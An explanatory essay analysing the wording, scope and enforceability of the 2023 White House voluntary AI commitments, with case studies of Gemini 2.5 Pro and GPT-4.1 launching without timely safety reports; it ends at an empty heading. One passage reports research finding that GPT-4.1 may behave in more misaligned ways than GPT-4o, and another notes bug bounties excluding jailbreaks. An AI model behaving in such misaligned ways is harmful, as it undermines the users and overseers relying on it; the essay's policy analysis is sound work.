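# Hedged wording in the 2023 White House AI commitments and the problem of judging compliance from public evidence

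## What did the companies promise in 2023, and who was meant to check?

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight voluntary pledges on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI) and public trust in it. President Joe Biden's administration brokered them with companies that develop or sell generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The White House published the pledges on 21 July 2023, and sixteen companies had accepted them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. The text sets no penalty for breaking a pledge.

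The companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined alone on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Elon Musk's xAI, another prominent developer, never appeared publicly among the signatories. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published in the weeks after the November 2024 election, leaves open whether the White House asked xAI to join.

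All sixteen companies accepted the same eight commitments, although their businesses are very different. OpenAI and Anthropic build large general-purpose models, while Scale AI became known for supplying labelled data to companies that build them. Wang and colleagues consider some of the commitments a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models.

There are also two versions of the text. The seven first-round companies accepted the version in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The second-round version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the eight headline promises word for word but adds several conditions and changes the scope clause, which limits some pledges to models above a stated level of power. When the White House announced Apple's signature, it did not specify which version Apple had accepted.

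### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the pledges under three headings. In plain words, each company promised the following.

Safety:

1. To red-team its models or systems, using both its own staff and outsiders. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm.
2. To work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

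Security:

3. To invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and against its own insiders. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model.
4. To give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for example through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for such reports.

Trust:

5. To develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks or provenance data, which is information attached to an image or recording that shows where it came from.
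6. To report publicly what its models or systems can do, where they fall short, which uses suit them and which do not, and what risks they pose to society.
7. To give priority to research on the risks of AI to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. To develop and deploy advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the original, a paragraph below each headline gives most of the detail. Under the first commitment, the companies agreed to give significant attention to five subjects when they red-team: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with hacking; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. They also agreed to draw on independent experts. Under the second, each company agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared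 safety standards.

The third commitment is the most like an instruction. A company must limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The fourth lets a company choose between creating bounties, contests or prizes for its AI systems and adding those systems to a bounty programme it already has. Under the fifth, a watermark or provenance record should identify the service or model that made the content, though not the user who asked for it. The company must also build a tool for checking whether content came from its system.

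By contrast, in the seventh commitment the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Almost any large technology company could probably point to something it does under each of these. The eighth similarly adds support for training students and workers and for helping citizens understand AI, with no indication of how much support would be enough.

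### What the text leaves out

On the day of the first signing, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, likewise spoke of "specific and concrete practices" in a company statement. Some of the commitments are concrete, such as restricting access to model weights. But the text gives readers little detail for judging whether a company has done what it promised.

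Neither version contains definitions. The first commitment applies to "major" public releases and the sixth to "significant" ones, but the White House did not define either word or say whether their meanings differ. The text also does not define red-teaming, the central activity of the first commitment, so it sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts.

The commitments set no deadlines. The July preamble says the companies are making them "immediately", which fixes when they promised but not when they must finish. This matters for the watermarking pledge, which covers systems a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system but sets no date for developing one. The order of testing and release is also less firm than the publicity suggested. The White House's September announcement described security testing of AI systems "before their release", and its July preamble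 described a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. The numbered commitment ties red-teaming to major releases without stating that it must come first. Everyone surely meant that it should, but a company's critics would have to argue from the commitment's purpose rather than its wording.

Wang and colleagues found that the text also lacks "decidable criteria" for judging whether a company's actions fulfil a commitment. They ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or on protecting children. They had to write their own criteria before they could score the companies. In their view, a better-drafted pledge would state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it.

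The provisions on reporting are also thin. In the first commitment, the companies promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in "transparency reports (described below)". The only description is in the sixth commitment, which calls for "reports" on new significant releases, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial tests of the model's fitness for release. The White House gave no template and named no office to receive the reports. In practice, developers have published reports called model cards or system cards, which cover a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Each company decides how long and how frank its card will be.

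### Who was meant to check

The text of the commitments does not assign anyone to check compliance. On the day they were announced, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report, pointed out that some of the pledges call for outside oversight of AI systems but don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues reached the same view two years later, calling it a key design flaw that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it.

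The administration described only a small role for itself. In its announcement, quoted by Wang and colleagues, it undertook to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which falls short of inspecting what they did. It followed the work of federal agencies more closely. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies tasks with due dates, and in July 2024 the White House published a fact sheet saying that they had completed every 270-day task on schedule and listing the results. The White House announced Apple's signature in the same fact sheet, but did not report what the fifteen earlier signatories had done to keep their pledges.

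Officials sometimes said whether companies had kept their commitments. At an event in Washington in September 2024, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that companies "have lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. This was the only commitment that anyone with an internet connection could look into. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports his remark.

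The sixth commitment is the only one of the eight that is mainly a promise to publish. Wang and colleagues also note that, apart from public reporting, the companies did not promise to release information about how they were meeting their pledges. The first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, but it relies on the same public reports. Some other pledges leave public evidence if a company keeps them. A bug bounty needs publicity to attract many reports, and a user may be able to find a watermark. But no company promised to report on its insider-threat programme, its exchanges with governments or the resources of its safety teams.

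In the July preamble, the White House described a broader duty on companies to assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks and to make the results public. However, this passage is outside the numbered list, and the September version has no preamble.

These gaps are partly explained by the fact that the commitments were meant to be temporary. In the same preamble, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended the pledges to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and in September the White House described the pledges as a bridge to government action. On this reading, the text needed no monitor of its own, because a later law would supply one, along with definitions and deadlines. In the meantime,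 however, the promises applied without any system for checking them. The executive order was not a lasting substitute. Wang and colleagues note that the government later rescinded it, while nobody undid the commitments.

### Three questions inside one

Judging whether a company kept its word means answering three questions: what the wording requires, what the company did, and what an outsider can know about what it did. A reviewer may be unable to answer any one of these even when the answers to the others are clear.

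Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounty programmes that excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI developers for a project called AI Lab Watch, knew about these exclusions. But he argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) that the pledge's language is so vague that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complies. More disclosure by the companies would therefore not have settled whether they had kept the pledge.

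The requirement to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it is fairly clear, and a company can check its own access records. Outsiders cannot check them, and the company may have good security reasons for not disclosing what it does. Non-disclosure is the absence of public evidence about a practice, whether or not the practice exists. It differs from noncompliance, which is failure to do what a commitment requires, whether or not outsiders can see it.

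Red-teaming is often only partly visible to the public. When a company announces that it has tested a model thoroughly, the public knows that some testing took place. But Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders still do not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for.

No official body was assigned to check compliance, so academics and journalists did it, and four of their reviews matter most here. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and looked for answers in all sixteen companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. For the first anniversary, in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each pledge, and all but Inflection replied. Transformer, an AI news publication, drew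 on Stein-Perlman's assessments for its anniversary article. Miller, writing for the regulatory news service MLex in November 2024, gathered progress updates from the original seven, although Inflection sent only a general statement.

Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, in documents they chose to publish or answers they chose to give. But Transformer repeated a Washington Post report in which an OpenAI whistleblower described a rushed week of internal testing for the GPT-4o model, and Miller quoted former employees who had testified before a Senate committee. No reviewer could demand a company's internal records.

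## Which models and releases did the promises cover, and for how long?

A reviewer must know whether the promises covered a model before judging whether the company should have tested it or reported on it. The commitments on red-teaming, protecting unreleased weights, bug bounties, watermarking and public reports apply only to models or systems "in scope". The pledges to share information, research societal risks and use AI for problems such as climate change have no such limit. These three pledges therefore still apply to a company with no model in scope, but outsiders can check very little of what it does to meet them.

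### Two scope clauses

In July 2023 the White House limited the model-specific pledges to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave the example of models more powerful than all already released models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. For the second round of companies, in September, the White House instead limited these pledges to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

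The change made sense for the companies that signed in September. A developer such as Cohere might release new models for years without surpassing OpenAI's, and the July clause would cover none of them, whereas the September clause covers each one that improves on Cohere's own best model.

The September clause is usually wider, because a model that is stronger than any other in the industry is normally stronger than its developer's earlier models too. One exception, probably an accident of drafting, arises because the July example refers to "released" models, while the September clause refers to models a company has "produced". Under the September wording, a company that finishes a very strong model, keeps it in-house and sells a weaker one could argue that the weaker model is not its most advanced and so falls outside the promise.

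It is unclear whether the seven July signatories adopted the September wording. The September document names no companies and includes no statement that it replaces the July text. In March 2025 Transformer was still quoting the July clause against Google. It seems safest to hold the first seven companies to the text they signed, which means Meta and Amazon made a narrower promise than Cohere.

### What does "current" mean?

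The word "current" in the July clause has two plausible readings. It could mean the frontier as of July 2023, in which case the promise covers every later model more powerful than GPT-4. It could also mean the frontier when each model is released, in which case the promise covers a model only if it is more powerful than every model already available.

Early commentators leaned towards the fixed reading. Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4. CNAS (2023) also thought they would exclude narrow-purpose systems without GPT-4's breadth. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, similarly described the pledges as covering "the next generation" of models,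 above those then on the market. But both readings covered the same models in July 2023, so neither commentator had to choose between them.

The bracketed list favours the fixed reading, since it ties "currently released" to models that people could use that summer. Yet the White House introduced the list with "e.g.", so the models on it are only examples of the frontier. "Frontier" also normally means the most advanced models at any given time. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's analysis for the research group GovAI, took the clause as a definition of frontier models in general. If that was the aim, a list fixed in 2023 would serve it badly.

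Both readings have awkward results. The fixed reading covers more models every year, including small and cheap ones, as the industry passes GPT-4. The moving reading weakens the third commitment, which protects the weights of unreleased models in scope. If a rival releases something better while a company is still preparing its own model, the company's model drops out of scope and the company no longer has to guard its weights, which presumably nobody intended. The moving reading also makes planning difficult, because a company has to start red-teaming before it knows what its competitors will have released by launch day.

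### A worked example

Neither version specifies how to measure a model's power or who would decide. The White House mentioned no benchmark (a standard test) or amount of computing power. The word "overall" suggests that leading in one skill is not enough, but a reviewer still has to choose how to combine the skills.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one possible stand-in. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score so that it can compare models released years apart. In a 2026 analysis, it used the index to identify the leading language model at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, typically keeping it for about seven weeks. All of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

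The table applies both readings of the July clause to six models, using Epoch's scores. GPT-4, the benchmark for the fixed reading, scores 125.8.

| Model | Company | Release | Score | In scope if "current" is fixed? | Best score already on release | In scope if "current" moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 | Yes | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | No |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 131.0 | Yes | 136.6 (o1-mini) | No |
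| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.9 | Yes | 142.7 (o1) | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | Yes | 144.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 137.5 | Yes | 144.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | Yes | 157.9 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | No |

On the moving reading, Meta and Microsoft had no language model in scope in the three years after they signed. The same appears to be true of Amazon and Inflection, neither of which ever led the index, although Epoch may not have scored their models. The promises to red-team models and report on them would therefore have covered nothing that four of the seven original signatories went on to release. It is hard to believe that the White House meant this when it announced the seven companies together, and this is perhaps the best argument against the moving reading.

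Had Meta signed in September 2023 instead of July, the September clause would have covered Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. Llama 3.1-405B was well ahead of Meta's previous best scored model, Llama 3-70B, at 122.5. Llama 4 Maverick improved on Llama 3.1-405B, and Muse Spark was more than twenty points above Maverick.

The index is only a rough guide. It measures language models, so it doesn't cover image generators, for which the July text seems to imply a separate frontier. Epoch also calculates the scores retrospectively and occasionally adjusts them, so a company could not have looked up these exact figures on launch day.

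Many of the gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4, so Llama 3.1-405B, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick may not have clearly passed even the fixed bar. Llama 3.1-405B also came within about a point of the record in July 2024. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader but acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. A reviewer who counted only those differences would find fewer models in scope on the moving reading.

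Another measure could rank the models differently. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model also led Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reports that it had 1,437 points, ahead of a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,406. On Epoch's index, the runner-up was o1, and the versions of GPT-4o that Epoch has scored are more than ten points behind o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both measures, but a company trying to show that its model was behind the frontier, or a critic trying to show the opposite, would have some choice of evidence.

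### What counts as a release?

The duties to red-team and report apply to a model in scope only if it is publicly released. The first commitment requires a red-teaming regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The sixth requires reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope".

The two sentences use different undefined adjectives and also place "new" differently. It describes the model in the first commitment but seems to describe the release in the sixth. On a strict reading, an updated version of an existing model might need a new report but not new red-teaming. The drafters probably did not intend this difference, since the sixth commitment calls for every report to include the results of adversarial testing.

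The word "public" is more useful because it excludes a model that only the developer's own staff use, however powerful it is and however long they use it. The third commitment still covers the weights of such a model if the model is in scope, but the company has not promised to red-team it under the first commitment or to tell anyone about it under the sixth.

A company can also release a model only through an API, which lets software developers build the model into their own products. This seems public enough if anyone can open an account and pay, but far fewer people will use the model than if it were in a popular chatbot. The company might therefore argue that the release is public but not "major".

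Testing under a code name is harder to classify. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-4.1 was available for two weeks before its launch as an unattributed preview named Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Outsiders could use the model, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it was theirs. Publishing a report under OpenAI's name at that stage would have revealed who made the model.

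Developers also attach labels such as "experimental" and "preview" to models that the public can already use. Neither version of the commitments has an exception for such models. Google, however, appears to treat these labels as a reason to handle a model differently. In a footnote to *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of published cards, the company notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only".

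On the moving reading, the choice of release date can decide whether a model is in scope. By Epoch's scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record when Google opened an experimental version to the public on 25 March 2025. Google released the finished version on 17 June with a slightly higher score, 146.2, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.1. If only the finished version counts as a release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already behind the frontier when it came out, and Google owed no report on it. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 is well within the margin of error, but any company that keeps a model in preview for long enough will often see a competitor overtake it.

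The comparison could also err in the other direction if the frontier included models that a company had announced but not released. Epoch dates the publication of o3 to December 2024, four months before its release. If o3 counted from that date, Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have been ahead of the frontier even in March. The July example refers to released models, which is a good reason to leave o3 out of that comparison.

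### Gemini 2.5 Pro

These questions arose in practice when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. A few days later, Transformer called the launch a breach of Google's promise to the US government, arguing that the model was "clearly in scope" because Google had described it as state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks. In the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) agreed that the White House commitments "almost certainly" covered the model.

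Google's own claims are better evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the frontier than Epoch's index is. Epoch's ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 overlap, so the scores alone do not prove it. But Google told customers that its model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It could hardly argue the opposite to a reviewer, and it does not seem to have done so. The model also passes the fixed test easily, so the dispute does not depend on the meaning of "current".

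The remaining issue was timing. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still published nothing. It released the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the public first got access to the model. In the card, Google called the model its most advanced for complex tasks and explained that it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series became generally available.

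A longer report followed in late June. In the Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) described this as months after the release of the full version. By Epoch's dates, it was less than two weeks after the finished version came out. The gap seems to arise because the two sources use different release dates for the model. Google and its critics also disagreed about when it was released.

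Google has a fairly good defence on the wording, because the commitments set no deadlines and Google did publish a report. A strict reader could find that a card three weeks late still fulfils the promise if its contents are adequate. Critics also found the contents thin. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, notes that the card's first version did not mention external testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to outside testers without naming them.

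The critics have the stronger argument about the commitment's purpose. In the sixth commitment, the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, whatever label Google put on it, so a report published only at general availability comes too late for them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan and Kahn that safety reporting was not keeping pace with releases. His complaint rests on an assumption most readers of the promise would have shared, that the report should arrive with the model.

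In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking separate pledges that companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Nolan reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline. Those two details would have settled the spring dispute under the White House text. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

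It is reasonable to say that Google fell short of what the public would have understood by its 2023 promise, but it is much harder to show that Google violated the promise as written.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI's dispute began on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API without a system card and with no plans to write one. A spokesperson explained to the technology news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) notes that OpenAI's releases normally come with a system card.

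Google had promised a report and delivered it late, whereas OpenAI claimed it did not need to produce one. The quoted statement does not mention the White House commitments, but it closely matches the moving reading of the July clause. On Epoch's index, GPT-4.1 was about five points behind o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and about seven behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September clause would have given the same result on a moving reading, because o1 was OpenAI's own model.

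Nolan gives a slightly different version of OpenAI's argument, naming o3 and o4-mini as the stronger models. OpenAI released those two on 16 April, after GPT-4.1, so strictly they were not yet part of the released frontier. OpenAI did not need them for its argument, since o1 was enough.

On the fixed reading, by contrast, GPT-4.1 was in scope, because it scored nearly twelve points above GPT-4 and Epoch's ranges for the two models do not overlap. OpenAI would have had to argue that the release was not "significant", which would have been difficult. Its launch post promoted the model as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o for building web pages, and reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time. Even if the API launch was too limited to count as significant, the move into ChatGPT a month later was broad enough. According to TechCrunch (2025), OpenAI began adding GPT-4.1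 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to free users as well.

The critics mostly objected on grounds other than scope. AI researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI was lowering its standards of transparency. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he hated the precedent, according to Wikipedia's article *GPT 4.1*. According to the same article, a team led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and another at the security start-up SplxAI separately found signs that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more prone to behaviour its developers did not want.

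That finding is a serious objection to the assumption behind the scope clause, that new dangers come from the most powerful models. A model can trail the frontier in overall ability and still behave worse than the model its users had before, and those users would benefit from a report. This is a reason to write a wider promise, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the one it had made.

Whether OpenAI complied depends almost entirely on what "current" means, and reasonable people could defend either answer. If its meaning moves over time, OpenAI has a sound excuse for GPT-4.1, but anyone who accepts that excuse should also accept that Meta and Microsoft did not have to report on any of the language models in the table.

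### When do the promises end?

Under both versions, the commitments remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify whose regulations would count, how much they would have to cover or who would announce that the commitments had ended.

Federal law is the most natural candidate to replace the promises. In its July preamble, the White House looked ahead to bipartisan legislation at home and treated work with allies on an international code of conduct as a separate project. But the clause is not limited to federal or even American law, so a company could argue that a state or European law on the same subjects had replaced its promises, especially if that law applied to the same models.

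That argument is harder to make for a narrow law because of the phrase "substantially the same issues". A state law that required developers to publish safety reports would overlap with the first and sixth commitments but not with most of the others, such as those on weight security and watermarking. The clause also has no provision for one commitment to lapse while the rest continue, so on the most natural reading, a law limited to reporting would not end any of them. A European law that covered testing, security and labelling would be a stronger candidate, although American users might object to a foreign law ending a promise made to their own government.

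The phrase "come into force" is also hard to apply when a law takes effect in stages. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until a year later. At the end of March 2025, as Transformer reported, the code of practice for those models was still in draft, and SB 53, a California bill on AI, had only just passed out of committee. Google or OpenAI would have had a weak case that spring for claiming that binding rules had already replaced the commitments.

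The clause also doesn't cover repeal. Biden's executive order was the nearest thing to federal rules on these subjects, and it was later withdrawn. Anyone who thought the order was enough to end the commitments would then have had to decide whether its withdrawal revived them.

Neither company seems to have argued that the 2023 promises had expired. Google told Fortune that a report was coming, and later that it was fulfilling its public commitments. OpenAI told TechCrunch that its model was not at the frontier.

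## What do the qualifying words let a company do?

Even when a model is clearly in scope, the commitments rarely specify how much a company must do. Many contain a qualifier, a word or phrase that narrows the promise or lets the company decide how far it goes. The table groups the main qualifiers by how they work. The third column gives the least a company could do without contradicting the text, and the fourth gives what a stricter reader could fairly ask for. The wording comes from the July version, and the September version repeats all of it.

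| Kind | Example (commitment) | Least conduct that would satisfy it | What a stricter reader would demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion over conduct | "as appropriate" (2, 5) | Some contact with the outside bodies the company thinks worth consulting | Regular contact with all of them, and a reason for leaving any out |
| Discretion over disclosure | "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" (6) | A report that omits any dangerous-capability test the company considers too sensitive | A report that names every test and its overall result, and omits only details that would help an attacker |
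| Effort | "Prioritize research" (7) | One funded project on bias or privacy | Staff and money that visibly rank above those for other research |
| Degree | "significant attention" (1) | A real test on each of the five listed subjects | Specialist testing on each, in proportion to the danger |
| Choice | "provenance, watermarking, or both" (5) | Whichever of the two is cheaper | Whichever survives ordinary copying and editing, or both if neither does |
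| Condition | "after the watermarking system is developed" (5) | Marks on systems launched after the company finishes, whenever that is | Prompt development, and marks on older systems when the company updates them |

### Discretion

"As appropriate" occurs twice in the White House's July text and in the same two places in the September text. Under the second commitment, companies will "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, as appropriate. Under the fifth, they will work, as appropriate, with industry peers and standards bodies on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated sound and images from other content. Neither version contains the more familiar "where appropriate".

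Both uses of the phrase concern cooperation with outsiders. It doesn't qualify the promises to red-team, protect weights or publish reports, so it weakens the commitments less than its reputation as a legal loophole might suggest. In practice, each company decides for itself what is appropriate, because the White House gave nobody the job of deciding. A stricter reader could argue that what is appropriate is an objective question, which a company can get wrong, and a court might well agree.

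Companies' discretion over disclosure matters more. Under the sixth commitment, a company's reports should cover its safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as it is responsible to publish them. This exception is reasonable because detailed results from a test on biological weapons might show a reader which questions the model answers well. But the company decides what is responsible, and an outsider who notices a gap in a report cannot tell whether the company withheld a result or never ran the test.

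The exception is narrow because it sits inside a bracket about evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. The same sentence lists the rest of the report's contents, including the results of adversarial testing, with no exception. This creates a small contradiction, because red-teaming a model for help with weapons is both a dangerous-capability evaluation and an adversarial test. The company may withhold the result under the first half of the sentence but is expected to report it under the second. The drafters almost certainly did not want companies to publish weapons details, so a sensible reader would extend the exception to cover them, though it would be much harder to extend it to a test for racial bias.

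The sentence also uses "should" where much of the text uses "will" or "commit to". This may only be a drafting habit, but a company could use it to argue that the list of contents is guidance and that the only firm promise is to publish some kind of report.

### Effort

"Work toward", "prioritize", "support" and "commit generally" promise activity rather than a result, so a company that tries and achieves nothing has still kept its word. Treaties contain similar language. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an article on how far international agreements resemble law, cites the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, under which members need only "endeavor" to adopt certain policies and "seek to promote" stability. The article calls such obligations hortatory and regards them as weak at best.

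The seventh commitment uses "prioritize," which seems stronger because a priority has to rank above something, but it does not specify what should rank below research on societal risks. That could be product development, other safety research or the company's spending on the same subject the year before.

The weakest wording is "commit generally", which applies to five aims in one sentence, including advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step towards these aims, even if the company also did things that worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with the child-protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The wording makes this score hard to fault,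 though it may seem generous. Encryption also protects privacy, which companies commit to advance in the same sentence, and the drafters did not rank the two aims.

The second commitment begins softly, with "Work toward information sharing", but the paragraph below it contains a firmer promise, in which each company commits to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. It is easy to check whether a company has joined a forum, but not what happens afterward, because the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on risks, and no company promised to share any particular thing through it. All sixteen companies passed Wang and colleagues' question about joining a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven passed the question about whether a forum shared information on risks.

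### Degree

The July text uses "robust" five times, but in the first commitment the word isn't part of the promise. The companies "understand" that robust red-teaming is essential, but they commit to a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime that draws on independent experts. Those adjectives are vague too, but an afternoon of improvised prompts by the company's own engineers would not meet any of them.

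"Significant attention" works similarly. A company that ignored one of the five listed subjects, such as a model's capacity to copy itself, has clearly not given it significant attention. Wang and colleagues gave credit for coverage only to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose exercises addressed all the listed risks. It is much harder to judge whether a company that ran one short test on each subject met the commitment.

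For the second round of companies, the White House added that this attention is due "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is reasonable for a company like Adobe, which need not test an image generator for its ability to control machinery. But the company decides what is relevant, and it may not know what a model can do until it tests the model. A developer that skips testing for hacking because it assumes the model cannot help with it is relying on the qualifier in the case where a test would be most useful.

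The third commitment requires the insider-threat programme to be "robust" and consistent with the protection the company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The second requirement is much more useful because someone inside the company could check it by comparing how the company guards its model weights with how it guards its source code, for example. But the standard depends on the company's own practice, so a firm that is careless with all its secrets has promised very little.

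The same commitment calls for an "appropriately secure" environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. Almost any security measure reduces that risk. A stricter reader would judge the security against the likely attackers. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that senior US officials had warned of attempts by adversaries such as China to steal leading companies' models. Security that keeps out only amateur hackers would not be appropriate against that threat, even though it reduces the risk.

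### Choices and conditions

Unlike the other qualifiers, a choice between options need not make a promise vague. Anyone with the right software can check an image for provenance data or a watermark, so it is clear when a company offers neither. But the company can choose the weaker option. Provenance data attached to a file usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot, whereas a good watermark is part of the image and can survive. The promise is to develop "robust" mechanisms, and a stricter reader would say that a label that disappears so easily is not robust. The bug bounty pledge also offers a choice.

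The watermarking condition is odder, because the company controls when the duty begins. If it launches a system a month before finishing its watermark, that system never has to carry one. A company that develops its watermark slowly therefore has fewer systems to mark than one that develops it promptly, although both made the same promise. The company must still develop the mechanism, so delaying forever would eventually break the commitment, but nobody could say exactly when.

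The fifth commitment also exempts content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content designed to be recognisable as AI-generated, such as the default voices of AI assistants. The exemption for assistant voices is fairly precise, but the one for unrealistic content could cover most of what a cartoon generator makes, and someone has to decide how unrealistic an image must be to qualify.

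The September version has a further condition in the first two commitments, that companies act "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A voluntary pledge shouldn't require a company to break the law, but a company writes its own contracts, so it could agree to a confidentiality clause and later cite it as a reason for not sharing information. Taken literally, though, the phrase restricts very little, because it is attached to statements that weren't firm promises. In the first commitment, it applies to what the companies "understand" about red-teaming, and in the second to what a forum "can" do.

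### Firm wording about private conduct

The sentence on access to model weights has almost none of this looseness. A company must limit access "to those whose job function requires it", with no "as appropriate" and no option of merely working towards that limit. If a marketing manager can download the weights of an unreleased model in scope, the company has broken the promise. A company could stretch "requires" by writing broad job descriptions, but someone with the access records and a staff list could easily decide most cases.

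Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies zero across the whole weight-security commitment, the lowest-scoring of the eight. A zero means that the reviewers found no public document good enough to earn a point. All sixteen companies passed the question on whether they report their models' capabilities, which falls under the sixth commitment. That commitment is heavily hedged, but it promises a publication, and companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do. The clearest instruction in the text, on weight security, therefore left outsiders with less public evidence than one of its hedged promises.

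### Vagueness and lack of enforcement

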